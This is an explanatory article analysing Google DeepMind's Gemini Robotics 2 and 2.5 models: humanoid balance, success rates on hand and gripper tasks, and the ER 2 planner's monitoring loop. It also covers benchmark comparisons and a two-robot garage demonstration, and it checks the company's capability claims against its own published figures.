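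| Step over to the shelves | Hold the can steady | Balance on one foot at a time with a load on one side |
| Put the can in the bin | Lower it without hitting the shelf above | Bend down, keep the hips back and stand up again |

An upper-body model could attempt the second stage if someone had placed the robot in front of the table. The other three stages require the legs. The stages also depend on each other, since a robot that stops 20 centimetres too far from the table has to lean further to grasp the can, which leaves it less room to correct a wobble.

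The last stage is probably the hardest for balance, because The Next Web describes the robot bending down to place the can. A 45-degree bend would move the example robot's centre of mass by more than 10 centimetres if the hips stayed where they were, while an empty can weighing half a kilogram would move it by only 0.4 centimetres. A full can would make the job somewhat harder because it would weigh more and the water would slosh.

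The demo shows that the model can link these movements from one request, but not how much the robot had practised with this can and these shelves, or how many attempts came before the one in the video.

### Success from shelf, table and floor

DeepMind also measured how often Apollo 2, fitted with Inspire hands, could pick things up at different heights. According to the charts in Parada's post, it succeeded 76.3% of the time from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor.

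The robot failed in 54.3% of its attempts from the floor, more than twice its 23.7% failure rate at the shelf. This is a serious weakness in a robot meant to tidy rooms, because much of the mess in a room is on the floor.

The percentages are reported without causes, so what follows is inference. Balance is the most obvious possible cause. Reaching the floor takes a deeper bend or squat than reaching a table, which leaves less room for error while the legs hold an awkward position. Even if the robot doesn't fall, a slight sway at the wrong moment could make the fingers close beside the object.

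Limited visibility may add about as much difficulty. When the robot crouches, its arms and knees can block the cameras' view of the object. The Gemini Robotics 1.5 paper had already listed limited visibility as a difficulty when Apollo was only working at a table. Objects on the floor can also be hard to grip for reasons unrelated to the legs, since a flat object has no edge for the fingers to get under and the floor stops a hand from reaching around it.

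Training data is another likely cause. DeepMind's earlier work on Apollo mainly involved table-top tasks, as did the ALOHA recordings that helped it. Unless DeepMind has since collected a great many demonstrations of crouching, the training data contains far fewer good examples of picking things up from the floor than from a table.

However, the shelf result doesn't fit this last explanation. If experience mattered most, the robot should have done best at the table, but it did better at the shelf. Perhaps the shelf was at a comfortable height and let the robot stand upright, whereas the table made it lean over the edge. The objects on the shelf may also have been easier to handle. If DeepMind made few attempts, the eight-point gap between shelf and table could be due to chance, but the gap of more than 20 points between table and floor is less likely to be.

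A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. The robot would pick up the same objects at several heights, and researchers would count falls, missed grasps and dropped objects separately. They could then repeat the floor test with an extra camera with a clear view. If success rose sharply, vision would be the main problem, but if it stayed near 46%, balance, grasping or training would be more likely.

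The July figures are not evidence of a decline from Gemini Robotics 1.5, because the earlier Apollo tests used different tasks and an older robot, and their main scores gave credit for unfinished work. Whole-body control also adds new ways to fail at an old task. If the robot has to walk to the table first, it can fail by stopping in the wrong place, before it moves its arm.

### Why the robot moves slowly

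Parada concedes that the robots move slowly, and The Next Web reports that they also pause to work out moves that a person makes without thinking.

The slowness may come partly from computation and partly from the need to keep balance. In the pendulum equation, acceleration depends on the distance between the centre of mass and the point where the floor pushes. To brake at 1 metre per second squared, the example robot has to push on the floor about 9 centimetres in front of its centre of mass, which is more than half of the 15 centimetres its feet provide in that direction. Braking at 0.2 metres per second squared takes less than 2 centimetres. When a robot moves gently, these forces are almost negligible, and it has more room left for errors, such as a wrong estimate of an object's weight.

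Slow movement also makes the VLA's delay matter less. At 5 centimetres a second, the robot travels just over a centimetre in 250 milliseconds, so a camera image that old is still nearly accurate.

The success rates need to be considered alongside the speed, because DeepMind could perhaps make the July model faster by accepting more failures, or improve its success rate by slowing it down further. Humanoid Guide similarly asks whether the control will hold up outside curated demos, "especially at speeds useful for real operations". The 20% to 30% speed gain of Gemini Robotics 2.5 would cut a one-minute job to between 42 and 50 seconds, depending on how DeepMind calculates the gain. That is a real improvement in a little over three months, but a person would still be much faster, moving the watering can in a few seconds.

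## How well can the robots use their hands?

Gemini Robotics 2 does some hand tasks well but often fails at others that look no harder. Using five-fingered SharpaWave hands, Apollo 2 succeeded in 92% of its attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of its attempts to install one. It failed more often than it succeeded at tying a trash bag, sealing a ziplock bag and using a dustpan. The Franka Duo, which has two-fingered grippers, scored higher, but on different tasks.

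### What makes handling difficult

Picking up a watering can doesn't take much precision, because the hand can close almost anywhere on the handle and squeezing too hard does no damage. Dexterous work is harder because the fingers have to control both the position of an object and the force on it, often while the object is moving.

Fingers turn an object through friction, which depends on how hard they press. If two fingertips on opposite sides of a light bulb twist it, each has to press with a force of at least

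N = T / (2μr)

T is the torque (turning force) needed to tighten the bulb, μ measures how well the fingertips grip the glass, and r is the bulb's radius. If the bulb needs 0.3 newton metres of torque, has a radius of 3 centimetres, and μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. If dust on the glass reduces μ to 0.3, the force rises to about 17 newtons. The fingers slip if they press too lightly and could break the bulb if they press far too hard.

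A camera can't measure this force directly, because a fingertip resting on a bulb looks almost the same as one pressing hard. Many robot hands press harder when the finger's target position lies further inside the object's surface. If the finger and the object together give way by 1 millimetre for every 5 newtons, the target positions for a light touch and a 10-newton grip are only 2 millimetres apart. Those 2 millimetres span two pixels in a camera image that is 1,000 pixels wide and covers a metre of table.

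The fingers also hide the places where precision matters most. To seal a ziplock bag, a robot has to pinch the seam between its thumb and finger, which hides the seam from a camera in its head. A camera on the wrist gets closer, but the fingers can block its view too.

Soft objects cause a different problem because they change shape as they fold. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid bulb, but no short list of numbers describes a plastic bag. Pulling one corner moves the rest of the bag in ways that depend on the creases and the trapped air. Two demonstrations of tying a bag will rarely start from the same shape. Simulation can't easily make up for a lack of demonstrations, because thin plastic is hard to simulate accurately.

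More joints make this harder. A typical parallel gripper has one degree of freedom, while a SharpaWave hand has 22. At 50 commands a second, the rate of the first Gemini Robotics model, a model would have to output 2,200 numbers a second for the fingers alone on two SharpaWave hands, compared with 100 for two grippers.

Demonstrations are also harder to record with a five-fingered hand. Operators often wear a glove or work in front of a camera, and software translates their finger positions to the robot's. The robot's fingers have slightly different proportions, so when the operator's fingertips meet in a pinch, the robot's may still be a few millimetres apart. Operators usually can't feel what the robot is touching and have to judge by eye, so the recordings include their fumbling.

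### The SharpaWave hand and its sense of touch

The SharpaWave is about the size of a human hand and averages more than four degrees of freedom per finger. In principle, it can roll a small object between its thumb and fingertips, or hold something with two fingers while a third pushes a button. A parallel gripper can do neither, so to turn an object, the robot has to rotate its whole wrist or put the object down and pick it up from another side.

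A gripper's simplicity is also an advantage. Its flat pads align a small part as they close, and the software has to control only how wide they open and how hard they squeeze. A five-fingered hand can knock the same part over if one finger touches it before the others.

Sharpa, which makes the hand, advertises touch sensors in the fingertips. Each sensor contains a tiny camera that films a soft skin from the inside. The skin deforms when it presses against something, and software uses the pattern to estimate where the contact is and how strong the force is. The sensor can also detect a sideways pull, which often comes just before an object slips. Cameras in the head or on the wrist have trouble providing this information.

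DeepMind has not said whether Gemini Robotics 2 uses these sensors. Neither Parada's description of the model's inputs nor the model card for On-Device 2 mentions touch. The main model probably doesn't use touch, since DeepMind would have had good reason to advertise it, as Figure did with Helix 02.

The model may still get some indirect information about force. If a finger stops before it reaches its target angle, it is probably pressing on something, and the joint readings would show that. The hand's own controller could also use the touch sensors to limit its grip without passing the readings on to the model.

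It is unclear how much touch input would improve the results. People with fingers numb from cold struggle to do up a button they can see, which suggests that touch could help a lot. But DeepMind's ALOHA 2 arms folded an origami fox without touch sensors, so vision and practice can be enough for some delicate tasks. Touch would also benefit less from web pretraining than vision does. The web has many pictures of light bulbs but almost no recordings of how one feels in the hand, so DeepMind would have to collect most of the touch data with robots.

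### The eight results

DeepMind published the following success rates in the charts of Parada's post. The same checkpoint operated both robots.

| Robot and end effector | Task | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Screw in a bulb | 36% |
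| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, Robotiq gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Franka Duo, Robotiq gripper | Tool kitting | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo, Robotiq gripper | General pick and place | 74.2% |

The five hand tasks average 49%, but that figure isn't typical of any of them, because the unscrewing task scored much higher than the other four, which average 38%. The ranking of those four means little. All five scores are multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 attempts per task, and if so, the trash bag and dustpan tasks differ by only three successes.

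The two bag tasks involve a soft object and forces that are hard to see. To tie a trash bag, the robot has to keep one end taut with one hand while the other hand passes plastic through a loop that keeps changing shape. If either hand lets go too soon, the knot comes apart. A ziplock bag closes when a narrow ridge snaps into a groove along its whole length. If the robot presses too lightly on any part of the seam, the bag stays open there, and a camera may not show the gap.

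The dustpan has the lowest score, which is surprising for a rigid object with a handle. It is probably difficult because the edge that must stay against the surface is far from the fingers. If the handle turns 3 degrees in the robot's grip, an edge 20 centimetres away rises about a centimetre, and crumbs pass underneath. The task may also require reaching towards the floor, where Apollo 2 had its worst results at picking things up.

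Of the three gripper tasks, precise insertion has the highest score (89.6%) and general pick and place the lowest, even though insertion sounds the most demanding. This may be because insertion involves less variety. An insertion test can reuse the same few parts, so the model can practise a narrow set of movements until they are accurate. "General" pick and place presumably involves many objects in many positions. Tool kitting, which means gathering a particular set of tools into a container, would fall between the two. If this is right, the insertion score shows that the model can be precise with parts it has practised on, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model would handle unfamiliar parts.

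### Why is it harder to screw in a bulb than to unscrew one?

The two bulb tasks are the most useful comparison in the table because they involved the same robot, hand and kind of object. DeepMind hasn't explained why the results differ by 56 percentage points, so the explanation below is an inference from the mechanics of the task.

When the robot starts to unscrew a bulb, the socket already holds the bulb in the right position. The fingers have to grip the glass and turn it. If they slip, the bulb stays in place and the robot can try again. The thread also guides the bulb as it comes out, so a slightly crooked twist does little harm.

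When the robot screws a bulb in, it has to line the bulb up with the socket itself. An ordinary household bulb has a base about 27 millimetres wide and moves about 3.6 millimetres into the socket with each turn. If the robot tilts the bulb by 4 degrees, one side of the base sits almost 2 millimetres higher than the other, which is about half the distance the bulb moves in one turn. The bulb can then catch at an angle and jam. The hand also hides part of the socket as it approaches, which makes a small tilt hard to see.

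Next, the robot has to push the bulb gently into the socket while turning it, so that the thread engages. Too little pressure lets the bulb spin without catching, and too much can wedge it in crooked. A person can feel the thread catch, but a model without touch has to infer it from a tiny movement of the bulb or from resistance at the robot's joints.

Both tasks take several turns, so the fingers have to let go and grip again. This is easy with a bulb already in the thread. But if the robot lets go before the thread has caught, the bulb may drop, which would probably end the attempt.

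It is also harder to tell when a bulb is fully tightened than when it is out of its socket, because a nearly tight bulb looks like a tight one. Hansen and Xu call knowing when a task is done one of the hardest challenges in robotics, and give tightening a light bulb as an example. Their post is about the planner, ER 2, which judges progress from video. DeepMind's charts don't show whether the planner was used in the bulb test, but the VLA would have the same problem without it.

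The robot could score low even if none of these steps is especially unreliable. If aligning the bulb, catching the thread, turning the bulb and stopping at the right moment each worked 77% of the time, the robot would complete all four in about 35% of its attempts. DeepMind could test part of this explanation by starting some attempts with the bulb already caught in the thread. If the robot then did much better, the main problem would probably be aligning the bulb and catching the thread.

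The lower score largely determines how often a robot can change a bulb. If the two stages are independent, a robot that unscrews the old bulb 92% of the time and screws in the new one 36% of the time will complete both stages in about 33% of attempts.

### Do grippers work better than hands?

Humanoid Guide described the results as "a widening gap between reliable gripper work and still fragile anthropomorphic manipulation". DeepMind's tests show this gap, but results from one release can't show that it is widening, and they don't show that grippers are better in general.

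The main reason is that the hands and the gripper were tested on different tasks. DeepMind's charts have no score for a gripper tying a trash bag or a SharpaWave hand doing precise insertion. The hands handled thin plastic, a screw thread and a cleaning tool, while the gripper tests, judging by their names, mostly involved picking up solid objects and putting them in the right place. If the hands had done the gripper's tasks, their average score might have been much higher.

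The robots also differed. The Franka Duo's arms are mounted on a fixed base, whereas Apollo 2 has to balance on its legs, and a slight sway can move its fingertips by more than the width of a ziplock seam. The cameras were probably in different places too.

Training data may have favoured the gripper. DeepMind had a large collection of ALOHA 2 demonstrations from robots with two-fingered grippers, and it had worked with Franka arms since the first Gemini Robotics. It has published nothing comparable for the SharpaWave hand. Motion transfer could carry over the path an arm takes to a bag, but demonstrations with two-fingered grippers don't show how to move a ring finger. Part of the gap may therefore reflect DeepMind's longer experience with grippers, and more demonstrations with the hand could narrow it.

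Grippers, especially in pairs, can evidently do some household work with soft plastic. When DeepMind introduced the first Gemini Robotics in March 2025, it advertised arms with two-fingered grippers packing a snack into a Ziploc bag. A company that needs to move boxes or sort solid parts has little reason to pay for 44 finger joints. The case for hands is stronger for tools and fastenings designed for people, but DeepMind's July scores on such tasks are mostly poor.

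A fair comparison would put both end effectors on the same arms and give the model a similar number of demonstrations for each. It would also include people steering the robot through the same tasks. If an operator could tie the bag 95% of the time with the SharpaWave and the model succeeded 44% of the time, the model would need improvement rather than the hand. If the operator also succeeded only 50% of the time, the hand or the controls would need work first, because it would be hard to get better training data from that operator.

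### What DeepMind advertised

Google DeepMind's promotional text makes the hands seem more capable than its charts do. On its product page, the company promises delicate actions "like screwing in a light bulb and tying knots", and its launch post gives tying knots and sealing a ziplock bag as examples. In tests, the success rates were 36% for screwing in a bulb, 44% for tying a trash bag (presumably the test of knots) and 40% for sealing a ziplock bag. Neither passage mentions unscrewing a bulb, the only hand task the robot did reliably.

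Saying that the robot can screw in a light bulb is accurate if "can" means that it sometimes succeeds, but most readers would probably expect it to succeed more often.

Google DeepMind rated the success of whole-body and gripper work as medium to high in the caption to the charts, but said that "multi-finger dexterous manipulation remains challenging". Parada writes in the launch post that DeepMind is still working towards human-level dexterity, and names precision and speed as the areas to improve. Kanishka Rao, a director of robotics at DeepMind, called true dexterity a distant goal in comments reported by The Next Web, and said that robots learn much less efficiently than people.

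Success rates alone can obscure Rao's point about learning. A child who has learned to screw in one bulb can usually manage a different bulb, a bottle cap or a garden hose with little more practice. DeepMind's eight figures don't show whether its model can do the same, because each describes a task that DeepMind chose for the test. The number of demonstrations also matters, since a score of 92% after ten would suggest much faster learning than the same score after thousands.

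### What changed with Gemini Robotics 2.5

Gemini Robotics 2.5, which DeepMind released in November 2026, seems to be a substantial improvement. DeepMind evaluated it on more than 200 real-world tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. According to 凤凰网, its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline's, depending on the type of task. The baseline was presumably Gemini Robotics 2.

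Besides picking things up, these tasks test using tools and handling soft objects. With tongs and pipettes, as with a dustpan, contact happens at the end of the tool, and the robot must also squeeze a pipette precisely. A bow is another soft object that changes shape as the robot works on it.

The percentages are almost certainly relative, because a gain of 100 percentage points would mean that the robot went from always failing to always succeeding on a whole category of tasks. A relative gain of 100% means that the success rate doubled. Applied to the July results, the reported range would give a new success rate of 47% to 72% for screwing in a bulb and 57% to 88% for the trash bag. These ranges are illustrations, and DeepMind's actual results on those tasks may fall outside them.

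A success rate can't exceed 100%, so it can double only from 50% or lower, and it can rise by 30% only from 77% or lower. If that range covers every type of task in the evaluation, the older model failed at least 23% of the time on each type. In that case, the new tests must have been harder on average than July's precise insertion test, where the gripper succeeded 89.6% of the time.

In the trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk containers and sorted them into the order the line needed, with a reported success rate of 96%. The result is useful for rigid parts, but it doesn't indicate much progress on bags, knots or screw threads, because a metal bracket keeps its shape and the robot only has to put it in the right container.

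In July, DeepMind still hoped to achieve human-level dexterity. In November, it claimed on the product page for Gemini Robotics 2.5 that the model "unlocks human-level dexterity" with 22-degree-of-freedom hands and grippers. The page gives no measurements to support this.

The 200-task evaluation, as 凤凰网 describes it, doesn't establish the claim either, because it compares one model with another. A model could double its predecessor's score and still be far worse than a person. To support the claim, DeepMind would need to time people on the same tasks and count their failures. Most adults can tie a trash bag in a few seconds almost every time, even with an unfamiliar brand.

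The sentence could also mean something weaker about hardware, that the model can now operate hands whose joints allow human-like movement. DeepMind had already demonstrated this in July. If DeepMind means that the robot is as good with its hands as a person, the published evidence doesn't support the claim. The model would have had to go from a 36% success rate with a light bulb to human skill in less than four months, but the reported range implies at most a doubling.

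## How does the system plan a long task and check its progress?

Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans a long task one step at a time. It gives each step to a vision-language-action model (VLA) or another program, checks the result on video, and moves on, tries again or requests help from a person. In DeepMind's tests, it did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6. But it correctly estimated how far a task had progressed only 57.4% of the time, and it scored 60% when it directed a real robot through a VLA.

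### Why the VLA needs a planner

VLAs train mainly on short recordings, such as a robot picking up one object. A VLA told to clear a table may manage each movement and still lose track of the job. Training on robot data can also damage the underlying model's reasoning ability.

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a planner helps. The Google DeepMind team ran the same VLA alone, with a simple planner, and with a carefully designed one. Each percentage below is an average over 1,000 simulated attempts.

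| Set-up | Short tasks | Long tasks | Indirect instructions | Fruits sorted by a real robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLA alone | 70% | 25% | 51% | 3 of 15 |
| Simple planner | 70% | 41% | 66% | 9 of 15 |
| Best planner | 78% | 67% | 81% | 12 of 15 |

The simple planner added nothing on short tasks, where there was little to plan. On long tasks, the best planner more than doubled the VLA's success rate. In simulation, the planner had an unfair advantage because it received data from the simulator about which objects were touching. The real ALOHA robot worked from camera images alone and still did much better with a planner, though the test had only five trials. In one run, the robot misplaced a fruit, and the planner got it to correct the mistake.

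The planners in these tests were Gemini 2.5 models, so the scores don't apply to ER 2. But small planners did about as well as large ones, as long as they could reason before answering. That may help explain why DeepMind built ER 2 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, which belongs to Google's faster, cheaper line. The study suggests that this choice may have sacrificed little planning performance.

### From a request to a tool call

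A developer first writes a list of tools that describes what the robot can do. Each entry has a name, a description and the details ER 2 must supply, such as a destination for a navigation program. ER 2 takes in the request and a camera image, then outputs text that names a tool and fills in the details. The developer's software runs the tool and returns the result, and ER 2 chooses the next step.

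Google's *Task orchestration* gives a small example in which a robot arm has to put a blue block in an orange bowl. ER 2 has two tools, one to move the arm and one to open or close the gripper. In the sample output, it makes nine calls to open the gripper, move the arm above the block, lower it, close the gripper, lift the block, move it to the bowl and release it. The output ends with a message that the task is complete.

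The robot in this example is a stand-in that prints text and reports success after every call. ER 2 gets only one photograph, at the start. If a real gripper had closed without grasping anything and the software had still reported success, ER 2 could not have detected the mistake. A reliable system therefore needs new images while the robot works.

The streaming version of ER 2 can receive them, but images alone don't make it respond. Google's *Robotics with streaming* recommends a "heartbeat", a short prompt that the developer's software sends every second with the latest image. The sample prompt gives ER 2 three possible responses:

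- If the current step is going well, or there is nothing to do, it acknowledges the message.
- If the step is complete, it sends the next instruction.
- If the whole job is done, it resets and informs the user.

Physical tools must be "blocking", meaning ER 2 waits for one movement to finish before ordering another. The heartbeat continues during the movement, so ER 2 can still check for a bad grasp or a spill. Hansen and Xu describe this as thinking about the next step while the robot acts.

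### A job with a failed step

Suppose a person asks Apollo 2 to put the watering can in the green bin and then bring over a mug. The run below is a hypothetical example, not a record of a DeepMind test.

| Latest camera image | ER 2's response |
| --- | --- |
| Can and mug on the table | Tell the VLA to pick up the can |
| Fingers closing on the handle | Acknowledge |
| Can in the robot's hand | Tell the VLA to put the can in the green bin |
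| Hand empty, can on the floor | Tell the VLA to pick up the can from the floor |
| Can still on the floor after two tries | Ask the person for help |
| Can in the bin, where the person put it | Tell the VLA to fetch the mug |
| Mug in the person's hand | Reset and report that the job is done |

The dropped can is the hardest point for the planner, because the step is neither going well nor complete. Google's sample prompt has no instruction for that case. Unless the developer added a rule, ER 2 would have to infer that it should try again. The developer's software would also need a way to cancel the old movement, or the robot might continue to the shelves without the can.

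Requests for help are also tool calls. ER 2 can't produce speech, so Google's guide suggests a function that sends its text to a speech program. The same function can send messages to another robot.

A second try helps a lot when the first often fails. In July, Apollo 2 picked objects up from the floor in 45.7% of attempts. If each attempt has the same chance of success, at least one of two tries would succeed about 71% of the time. But the robot tries again only if ER 2 detects the failure. If ER 2 detected 82% of failures, the success rate would fall to about 66%.

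Hu and colleagues compared three ways to decide when the VLA should hand control back to the planner. Checking whether the step had succeeded worked consistently well, even when the check was sometimes wrong. Having the planner predict how long a step would take worked worst, probably because a VLA may grasp an object at once or fumble for ten seconds. A fixed interval of four to eight seconds was a reasonable compromise between performance and computation. Google's heartbeat is a success check that runs on a much shorter timer.

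The researchers also gave the planner a longer history of the current job, which made little difference, but their tasks took place on a table in full view of the cameras. Memory would probably matter more for a humanoid that leaves the room, because it has to keep track of things it can no longer see. ER 2 can take in about 131,000 tokens (small units of text, image or sound) at once, and a long video gradually uses them up.

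### What happens between frames

The streaming version accepts at most one video frame a second. That is enough to follow a robot walking slowly to a shelf, but it can miss fast events that begin and end between frames.

A can that falls from a hand 0.9 metres above the floor lands after

t = √(2 × 0.9 / 9.8) ≈ 0.43 seconds

At one frame a second, there is a 43% chance that an image will show the can falling. The first image of the can on the floor comes an average of half a second after it lands, and at most a full second. ER 2's response time and the network add more delay, so ER 2 can order a new attempt but can't react in time to stop the fall.

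It may miss some events entirely. If a can slips in the robot's fingers and settles within half a second, the images before and after can look almost identical, even though the grip is now worse. The VLA has a better chance of detecting the slip, since the first Gemini Robotics processed about four images a second. Faster events, such as a stumble, need a controller on the robot.

Sending heartbeats more often wouldn't get around the limit on video, and it could keep ER 2 from finishing its responses. Each heartbeat counts as a user message and interrupts any response in progress, according to a Chinese version of the guide, Google's *支持流式传输的机器人*. A developer who wants ER 2 to think for three seconds about a difficult step has to send heartbeats less often, which leaves the robot unobserved for longer.

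Parada describes tasks that last several minutes and involve "hundreds of decisions". At one heartbeat a second, a five-minute job requires 300 judgements. If ER 2 got 1% of them wrong, it would make an average of three mistakes per job. Many would be harmless, such as recognising a finished step one second late, but moving on before the can was in the bin could cause the later steps to fail.

### Spot fetches a snack

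In the popcorn demo with Spot, the planner, ER 2, works without a VLA. It responds to a request in ordinary language by calling the robot's built-in functions. Google has published the code. Agentpedia's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Developer Guide* describes a server that exchanges video and messages with ER 2, a dispatcher that passes on its tool calls, and an adapter that translates them for Spot.

Boston Dynamics had tried a similar arrangement with ER 1.5. In a project that grew out of a 2025 hackathon, Spot picked up shoes and soda cans in a living room. The company's *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* explains that the team wrote plain-language prompts instead of a state machine, a program that defines every step and every permitted switch between steps. A software layer connected the model to Spot's functions.

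The main benefit for a developer is flexibility. A state machine written to fetch popcorn needs new rules if the user wants crisps from another room, while ER 2 may need only a new request. The drawback is that nobody can list in advance everything ER 2 might do.

Spot's own software handles balance and walking, so the demo doesn't test DeepMind's whole-body control. It also has no reported success rate. It does show that ER 2 can be useful on a robot that already has working movement control.

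### How well does ER 2 judge what it sees?

DeepMind tested several skills that the loop depends on. Progress classification means watching a video and choosing one of five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. Success detection is a yes-or-no judgement about whether the robot has done what it was told. Instrument reading means getting the right value from a gauge, thermometer, ruler or display. These are the results in the charts of Hansen and Xu's post, where Google DeepMind compared ER 2 with its own models and with general models from OpenAI and Anthropic:

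| Test | ER 2 | ER 1.6 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT 5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress classification | 57.4% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 37.1% |
| Success detection, images | 87.7% | 82.9% | 83.3% | 83.1% | 83.6% |
| Success detection, video | 82.4% | 76.0% | 75.4% | 74.7% | 81.0% |
| Instrument reading | 65.7% | 52.8% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 53.0% |

ER 2's clearest lead is in progress classification, but it still chose the wrong band 42.6% of the time, compared with 80% for random guessing. The accuracy figure counts all errors equally, although larger ones can do more harm. If the robot is 41% of the way through a job, choosing 20–40% would probably matter little, but choosing 80–100% may cause ER 2 to stop monitoring too early.

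Success detection matters more directly because it determines whether the robot retries a step or goes on to the next one (Graesser and Xu, 2026, *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*). On video, ER 2 led Claude Opus 5 by only 1.4 percentage points and was wrong in 17.6% of cases. Its error rate on a real job could be lower, because the test may contain unusually difficult clips and a robot that keeps watching gets another chance to judge the step a second later.

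Repeated checking doesn't always help, though. Huang, Zhao and colleagues found in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) that models reviewing their own work sometimes changed a correct judgement to a wrong one.

Scores for reading instruments depend heavily on the test. In April, ER 1.6 read 86% of instruments correctly, or 93% when it could zoom in and run code to measure the dial. In July, the same model scored 52.8% on a harder, broader test with ten types of instrument. ER 2's streaming version can't run code, so a robot that needs the zoom-and-measure method has to send the image to the standard version.

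Moment finding is the task of giving the time at which something happens in a video, such as when a cup is full. ER 2 was accurate 91.3% of the time, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. An error of that size hardly matters when placing a can in a bin, but if coffee flows at 50 millilitres a second, it means pouring about 48 millilitres too much or too little.

This figure measures how far off ER 2's answer is, not how long ER 2 takes to respond. Hansen and Xu also claim "sub-second latency" and say that ER 2 runs four times as fast as much larger models that get similar results. Both the error and the delay matter when a robot is pouring coffee.

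ER 2 scores much higher at finding moments than at judging progress. The scores aren't directly comparable, but one likely reason for the gap is that a recorded video also shows what happens after the event. Once the hand has moved away and the cup is full, it's easier to identify when the pouring should have stopped. A robot in the middle of a job doesn't have that later footage, so the 91.3% may overstate how well ER 2 would do in live work.

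The rival models in DeepMind's charts are also no longer the newest. In October, Huang and colleagues tested ten models, including newer ones from the same three companies, on 157 planning tasks and 182 robot-handling tasks. OpenAI's Astra completed 80.3% of the planning tasks, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the best handling score, at 47.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 70.1% on planning and 44.0% on handling. The study didn't include ER 2, so it doesn't show whether DeepMind's specialist planner still leads. The tested models still often stopped before the job was physically finished. For example, a model might approach a seat and issue the command to sit without ending up seated.

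### Directing a VLA and directing a person

DeepMind also tested how well the planner directs whatever carries out its instructions, whether a VLA or a human teleoperator.

| Who or what carried out the steps | ER 1.6 | ER 2 | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLA on a real robot | 48.6% | 60.0% | 11.4 |
| VLA in simulation | 37.4% | 42.9% | 5.5 |
| Human teleoperator | 63.6% | 74.0% | 10.4 |

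ER 2 did better in all three cases. If DeepMind kept everything else the same, the gains come from better planning and checking. The gain in simulation is small in absolute terms, but it is 15% of the starting score, close to the 16% gain with a person. Similar relative gains are roughly what one would expect if an unreliable VLA causes a fixed share of good plans to fail.

The 14-point gap between the person and the real VLA suggests that many failures arise when the robot carries out a step. The simplest interpretation is that the person follows every instruction perfectly. The planner would then account for the 26% failure rate with the person, and the VLA would add another 14 points, so the planner would cause more failures than the VLA.

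That reading is too simple because the operator's common sense hides some of the planner's errors. A person told to "put it away" can guess what "it" is and where it goes, and may ignore a mistaken instruction without saying so. An operator who heard only the current step and didn't know the overall goal would expose more of these errors. Operators also drop things, which would make the planner look worse than it is. The scores alone don't show how large either effect was, or whether the tasks were equally hard in all three cases.

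A VLA trained on real camera images can struggle with artificial ones, which may explain the low score in simulation. The 17-point difference between the two VLA scores may therefore have little to do with planning.

DeepMind's researchers sorted the 1.5 generation's failures by cause. The system with the ER planner failed 22% of the time. Wrong plans or instructions accounted for 9 percentage points, failed movements for another 9, and ending a step too early or too late for 4. When a general Gemini model did the planning instead, wrong plans alone accounted for 25.5 points. ER 2 was tested on different tasks, so these shares can't be applied to it, but they make it plausible that planning and movement both still cause many of its failures.

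Some failures come from the combination of planner and VLA. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a VLA on a single instruction and found that it responded less well to others, so a planner's instruction could be clear to a person but useless to that VLA. In these tests, which used Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models as planners, the system's success rate fell from 73.3% to 32.0%.

A developer can connect ER 2 to any VLA, but the results depend on how well the VLA follows instructions worded differently from those in its training data. Parada presents Gemini Robotics 2.5 as more reliable than earlier VLAs. That should narrow the gap between the robot and the human operator, as long as the VLA also interprets the planner's instructions correctly.

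## How do several robots work on one task?

In DeepMind's July 2026 demonstration, the Apollo 2 humanoid and a two-armed Franka F3 Duo tidied a garage together. Each robot apparently ran its own copy of the planner, and the copies coordinated by sending each other messages. DeepMind doesn't seem to have published a success rate for the pair, or a comparison with one robot doing the same job alone.

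### Tidying a garage

Hansen and Xu name the two robots but don't describe the job. The most detailed written account is second-hand. It comes from *Gemini Robotics 2: How Google's AI Gives Humanoids Full-Body Control*, a blog post by MindStudio, a company that sells AI software. The robots were told to take a scrubbing mitt and a spray bottle to a bin, pack all the tools into their kit, and put the kit away. One robot finished its part, then called on the other to finish packing the tools and close up.

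MindStudio doesn't specify which robot did which part. Apollo 2 probably carried the cleaning things, since it can walk, and the Duo probably packed the tools, since tool kitting was one of its tests in July. But The Next Web mentions a wheeled machine and a humanoid splitting a task. If the Duo was on wheels, it could have done some of the carrying too.

One robot handed responsibility for the job to the other, and the account doesn't mention either one passing an object. Handing over responsibility is easier than handing over an object, because the second robot only has to detect when it's time to start.

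DeepMind doesn't state in the text of its launch posts whether the video was cut or sped up, so the footage isn't reliable evidence of how fast the robots work. It shows that two robots with very different bodies can finish a shared household job at least once, but not how often they would succeed or how well they would work in a garage they hadn't practised in.

Parada says that a robot can team up with others "to finish the job faster", and that a team can handle work a single robot couldn't do alone. DeepMind would have to time one robot on the same job to test the first claim, and show that one robot can't do the job to support the second. Apollo 2 has legs and two hands, so it could at least attempt every part of the garage job alone, perhaps slowly and with more mistakes.

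DeepMind has added no figures since. It still says on the *Gemini Robotics 2.5* page that two robots can "divide labor to complete a single task", the same wording as in the July version.

### How much time can a second robot save?

Two robots can halve the time a job takes only if they can both work throughout. Often one has to wait, because some steps can't start until others are finished.

Suppose the garage job has four steps. The times here are invented, and each step takes the same time whichever robot does it.

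| Step | Time | Has to wait for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carry the mitt and bottle from the bench to the bin | 60 s | Nothing |
| Pack the tools into their kit on the bench | 90 s | A clear bench |
| Close the kit and put it away | 30 s | The packed tools |
| Coil up a hose by the door | 60 s | Nothing |

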